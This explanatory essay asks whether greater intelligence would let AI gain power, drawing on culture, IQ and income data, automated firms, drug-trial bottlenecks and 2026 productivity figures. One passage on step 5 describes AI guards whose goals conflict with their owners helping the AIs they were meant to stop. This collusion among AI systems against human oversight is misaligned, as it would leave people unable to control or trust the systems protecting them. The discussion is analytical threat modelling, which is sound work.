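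However, culture is only useful to a mind that can absorb it. In 1931, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee named Gua into their home and raised her with their baby son for nine months. She never learned to speak, although she heard the same language as the boy.

The two explanations are compatible. Some change in individual minds let our ancestors learn much more from one another, and the knowledge they accumulated then produced most of the returns. This is evidence against treating step 4 as a general law, because a change in the brain eventually brought far larger returns than anyone could have predicted from the abilities of apes. The returns came slowly, but some came before farming. By the time farming began, people had settled every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees had stayed in Africa.

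The cultural explanation is less reassuring about AI than it may seem, because a language model starts with much of human culture. Barak and Edelman estimate that an average worker reads or hears about two million tokens (words or parts of words) a year at work, and that future AIs will train on about a trillion. That is about half a million years' worth, although their essay mistakenly gives five million. But a lot of culture has never been written down. Noah Smith gives the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes extremely smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines. Its employees rely on many small tricks, and no one knows them all. An AI would have to watch the employees work or rediscover the tricks through trial and error.

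### Why groups may gain more than individuals

Patel makes a similar argument about countries, citing the economist Garett Jones. Jones argues that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with its prosperity. Jones estimates that one more IQ point goes with about 1% higher pay for an individual and about 6% higher income per person for a country. Over ten points, those rates would compound to about 10% and 79%, respectively.

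Jones attributes the gap to spillovers, the benefits that one person's intelligence brings to others. He thinks people with higher scores save more, cooperate more readily, and are better at work where one mistake can ruin the whole product. Their neighbours gain from the investment and better institutions that result. If he is right, studies of individuals' pay miss most of what intelligence contributes.

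But the country figures are unreliable. Many come from a collection by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, who often relied on small or unrepresentative samples and estimated some countries' averages from their neighbours' scores. Their 2002 figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish home for people with developmental disabilities. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues later reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found considerably higher averages than Lynn had reported.

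Wealth and test scores also affect each other. Richer countries have better schools, food and health care, all of which raise scores. Average scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. Some of the 6% is therefore probably the effect of wealth on scores.

The contrast between correlations would be poor evidence of spillovers even with perfect data. Suppose each person's income depended only on their own score and luck. Individual incomes would correlate weakly with scores because luck varies so much. But luck cancels out when we average over millions of people, so the correlation between countries would be close to perfect even if no one's intelligence benefited anyone else. The gap between 1% and 6% is better evidence, because averaging out luck would not create it. Intelligence may well raise income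 more for groups than for individuals, but we don't know how much more.

### Firms made of copies

The automated firms that Patel expects to outcompete everyone else would have a large advantage over human ones because they could make a thousand copies of their best worker overnight, each with everything that worker had learned. A human company has to hire other people and spend months training them, and it loses what they know when they leave.

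As a hypothetical example, if the best of a company's thousand engineers produces three times as much as the average one, replacing them all with copies of the best would triple the company's output. If the copies also worked ten times as fast as people, output would rise thirtyfold. None of this gain requires a worker more intelligent than the best human engineer, so diminishing returns to intelligence wouldn't prevent any of it.

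One of Patel's readers doubted that outcompeting people differs much from outthinking them, since Amazon beats its rivals partly by thinking hard about its supply chain. If an AI can become an organisation by copying itself, then for step 5 we should look at what large organisations have achieved rather than at studies of powerful individuals.

A group of copies of an AI would have its own weaknesses. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so if one of a thousand copies misreads a contract, the rest may misread it too, whereas at least one of a thousand different people would probably notice the mistake. Copies that do different jobs for different managers might also work against each other.

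Each copy also needs hardware. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers whether AI could keep improving AI software without more chips, and calls a shortage of computing power the best objection. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that if progress comes mostly from larger machines, an AI would have to acquire hardware to improve itself. But companies can build more chips and data centres much faster than a country can raise more engineers. Smith thinks that making many copies of an AI could bring large economic gains even if no AI ever far exceeds human intelligence.

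The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* argues that large AI models are more like libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise how people deal with one another, and that it is a mistake to think of them as future agents with their own motives. If this is right, an automated firm would give power to its owners rather than its software. Step 5 would then be true, but the firm's competitors would still go out of business.

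### Would the human explanations apply to AI?

Very able people often lack power for reasons that might not apply to a machine.

| Why very able people often lack power | Would this hold back an AI? |
|---|---|
| They prefer other work | Only if its training gave it such a preference |
| There are very few of them | No, because people can copy it |
| They lack social skill or drive | Possibly, depending on its training |
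| Followers can't understand them | Probably less, because it can explain things differently to each person |
| They have no office, money or legal authority | Yes, unless people lend it theirs |

A person who spends evenings meeting future bosses has less time to become a great engineer. A commenter on *Returns to intelligence* thinks this trade-off doesn't naturally carry over to AI. Training takes computing power, but a model that has learned physics can also learn law and negotiation without being limited to the years a person has for study. The best human physicist is rarely also the best negotiator, but one AI could be very good at both.

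*The Bullseye Framework*, a forum post that argues against AI doom, says an AI would have to be close to the best at many skills to conquer the world, including engineering, communication and running large organisations. It calls this very unlikely because it is very unlikely for a human. But a human has one working life to learn those skills, so the comparison shows little about a system with much more time to practise.

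An AI may not need to be the best at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes drawn positions that a leading chess program misjudges as winning. The program still beats every human. Weaknesses matter more when opponents can find and exploit them, as political rivals would try to do. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, beat a top program in 14 of 15 games by using a blind spot that another computer program had discovered.

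Legal standing is the explanation that applies most strongly to AI. An AI can't own property or hold office, so it can't buy shares or stand for parliament as a clever outsider can. Barak and Edelman also doubt that boards would blindly trust an AI chief executive, particularly if it couldn't explain its strategy. They contrast such a chief executive with an AI adviser that might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and could give reasons people can assess.

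An AI that only advises could still end up making most of the decisions. A manager who approves every recommendation because the last thousand worked out well keeps the legal authority but has handed over most of the decision. Competition could push companies to do this, since a firm that checks every recommendation will be slower than one that doesn't.

For step 5, Barak and Edelman rely on people having powerful AI tools of their own. One critic replied that people would then depend on some AIs to restrain others. If many of those systems had goals that conflicted with their owners', the AIs guarding people might help the ones they were supposed to stop. So this defence depends on whether developers can make the guards trustworthy, which we can't learn from test scores.

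### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an ordinary economy

AI's progress in 2026 offers some direct evidence about minds beyond the human range. AI had already passed the bar exam in 2023, reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and gold in 2025, and begun to co-author new proofs (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, guided the company's AI, Claude, but said it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

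Claude proved the hypothesis after the best mathematicians had failed to for 167 years, so in mathematics, returns did not run out at the top of the human range. We can't tell from this alone whether each further step of ability adds more or less than the last, or how much of the success came from speed and memory. It also doesn't show that mathematical ability brings power, since Claude gained no money or office from the proof.

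The proof also shows how people can benefit from reasoning they could never follow in full. Its first version was 17 million lines long, written in a language that lets a computer check every step. Barak and Edelman expected this kind of arrangement because checking an answer is usually much easier than finding it, but there is no such check for a ten-year business plan.

AI is also speeding up AI research. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. An intelligence explosion would require this feedback, but METR's estimate doesn't show whether the next doubling will be harder.

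Outside research, much less had changed. Smith wrote in July 2026 that machines were now smarter than people, yet people still commuted, sat in front of computers and collected their pay much as before. Employment had not changed much, and productivity growth was decent but unremarkable. He had written in February, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), that humanity's destiny was mostly out of its hands. He compared his pet rabbit, which had bitten his finger by accident, with a tiger, which would have killed him. The two articles are compatible, because something dangerous can leave daily life unchanged for months.

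### Smith's explanation and Teslo's

Smith considered whether people were already close to the limit in some kinds of thinking, such as drawing conclusions from limited evidence and making everyday judgements. He said that talking about mathematics with Terence Tao, often described as the greatest living mathematician, is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person when discussing where to have lunch. People may already choose restaurants about as well as is possible.

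In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026), the writer and genomics researcher Ruxandra Teslo argues that obstacles outside the mind limit what intelligence can achieve. The number of new drugs approved per dollar of research fell for decades, even as scientific tools became far more powerful. Clinical trials, which test drugs on people, now take about seven years and cost over a billion dollars per drug. If designing a drug took another five years, an AI that designed it instantly would cut the total from twelve years to seven. Making the AI a thousand times more intelligent would save no more time unless it also shortened the trials.

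Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI will design drugs so good that trials might take only a year. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo replies that he is confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Tests on rats predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work, so about 84% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. But fractures are rare, so researchers must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

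This example favours Teslo's explanation over Smith's, at least for medicine. Researchers in this field are already good at choosing drugs, but slow trials still put investors off. If she is right, reform would do more than extra intelligence. She says Australian researchers can start early trials about twice as fast as Americans because most such trials in Australia need approval only from an ethics committee, although the speed estimate comes from informal interviews.

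Both explanations imply diminishing returns to intelligence. If people are already near the limit of good judgement, a better mind gains little whatever else changes. But if slow trials are the obstacle, a reform that sped them up could sharply increase the return to intelligence.

Greater intelligence may help overcome political obstacles. Someone from an AI company told Teslo over dinner that AI would soon be extremely persuasive and already beat professional debaters on some tests. She was not convinced. Getting a legislature to change its drug laws is much harder than winning a debate, because it takes allies, timing and often an election. But if an AI could reliably get such laws changed, Teslo's obstacles would no longer limit it, and step 5 would be seriously weakened.

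Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that AI is a normal technology, have started a research lab to study such obstacles. According to Neely's *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (2026), they want to take both AI's potential and the bottlenecks seriously, and to ask how institutions such as clinical trials could be redesigned.

### Productivity since July

American productivity has grown faster since Smith wrote. On 8 December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) called this the strongest increase in six years.

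| Period | Annual growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| Average since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

Productivity growth over the whole year was only slightly above the long-run average, so Smith's description still mostly holds. A single quarter is too noisy to show a new trend. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the bureau initially put the quarterly rate at 3.6% and the yearly rate at 2.1%. Over the year, productivity rose by 5.0% in corporations outside finance but fell by 0.1% in manufacturing. None of these numbers shows how much of the change AI caused.

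Gains from AI may also be slow to appear because companies have to spend first. *AI anxiety* describes how early spending on a new technology, including retraining workers, can lower measured output before the benefits arrive, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, reported that in the third quarter of 2025 America's largest technology firms for the first time invested more than they earned from their operations. It concluded that AI was, for now, using resources faster than it generated returns.

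According to a summary of his talk in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), Tyler Cowen thinks human bottlenecks will limit AI's lasting effect to raising economic growth from about 2% a year to about 2.5%. That is far below the explosive growth some forecasters expect, but it would still make the economy about 28% larger after fifty years than it would otherwise have been. Even if a whole country grows slowly, the few companies that use AI best could gain hugely.

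The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that workers received 52.7% of output as pay and benefits in the third quarter, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. That share was falling long before modern AI, so AI may have little to do with the new low. If AI starts to push it down further, company owners will gain income and influence at their workers' expense, whether or not any AI ever holds power.
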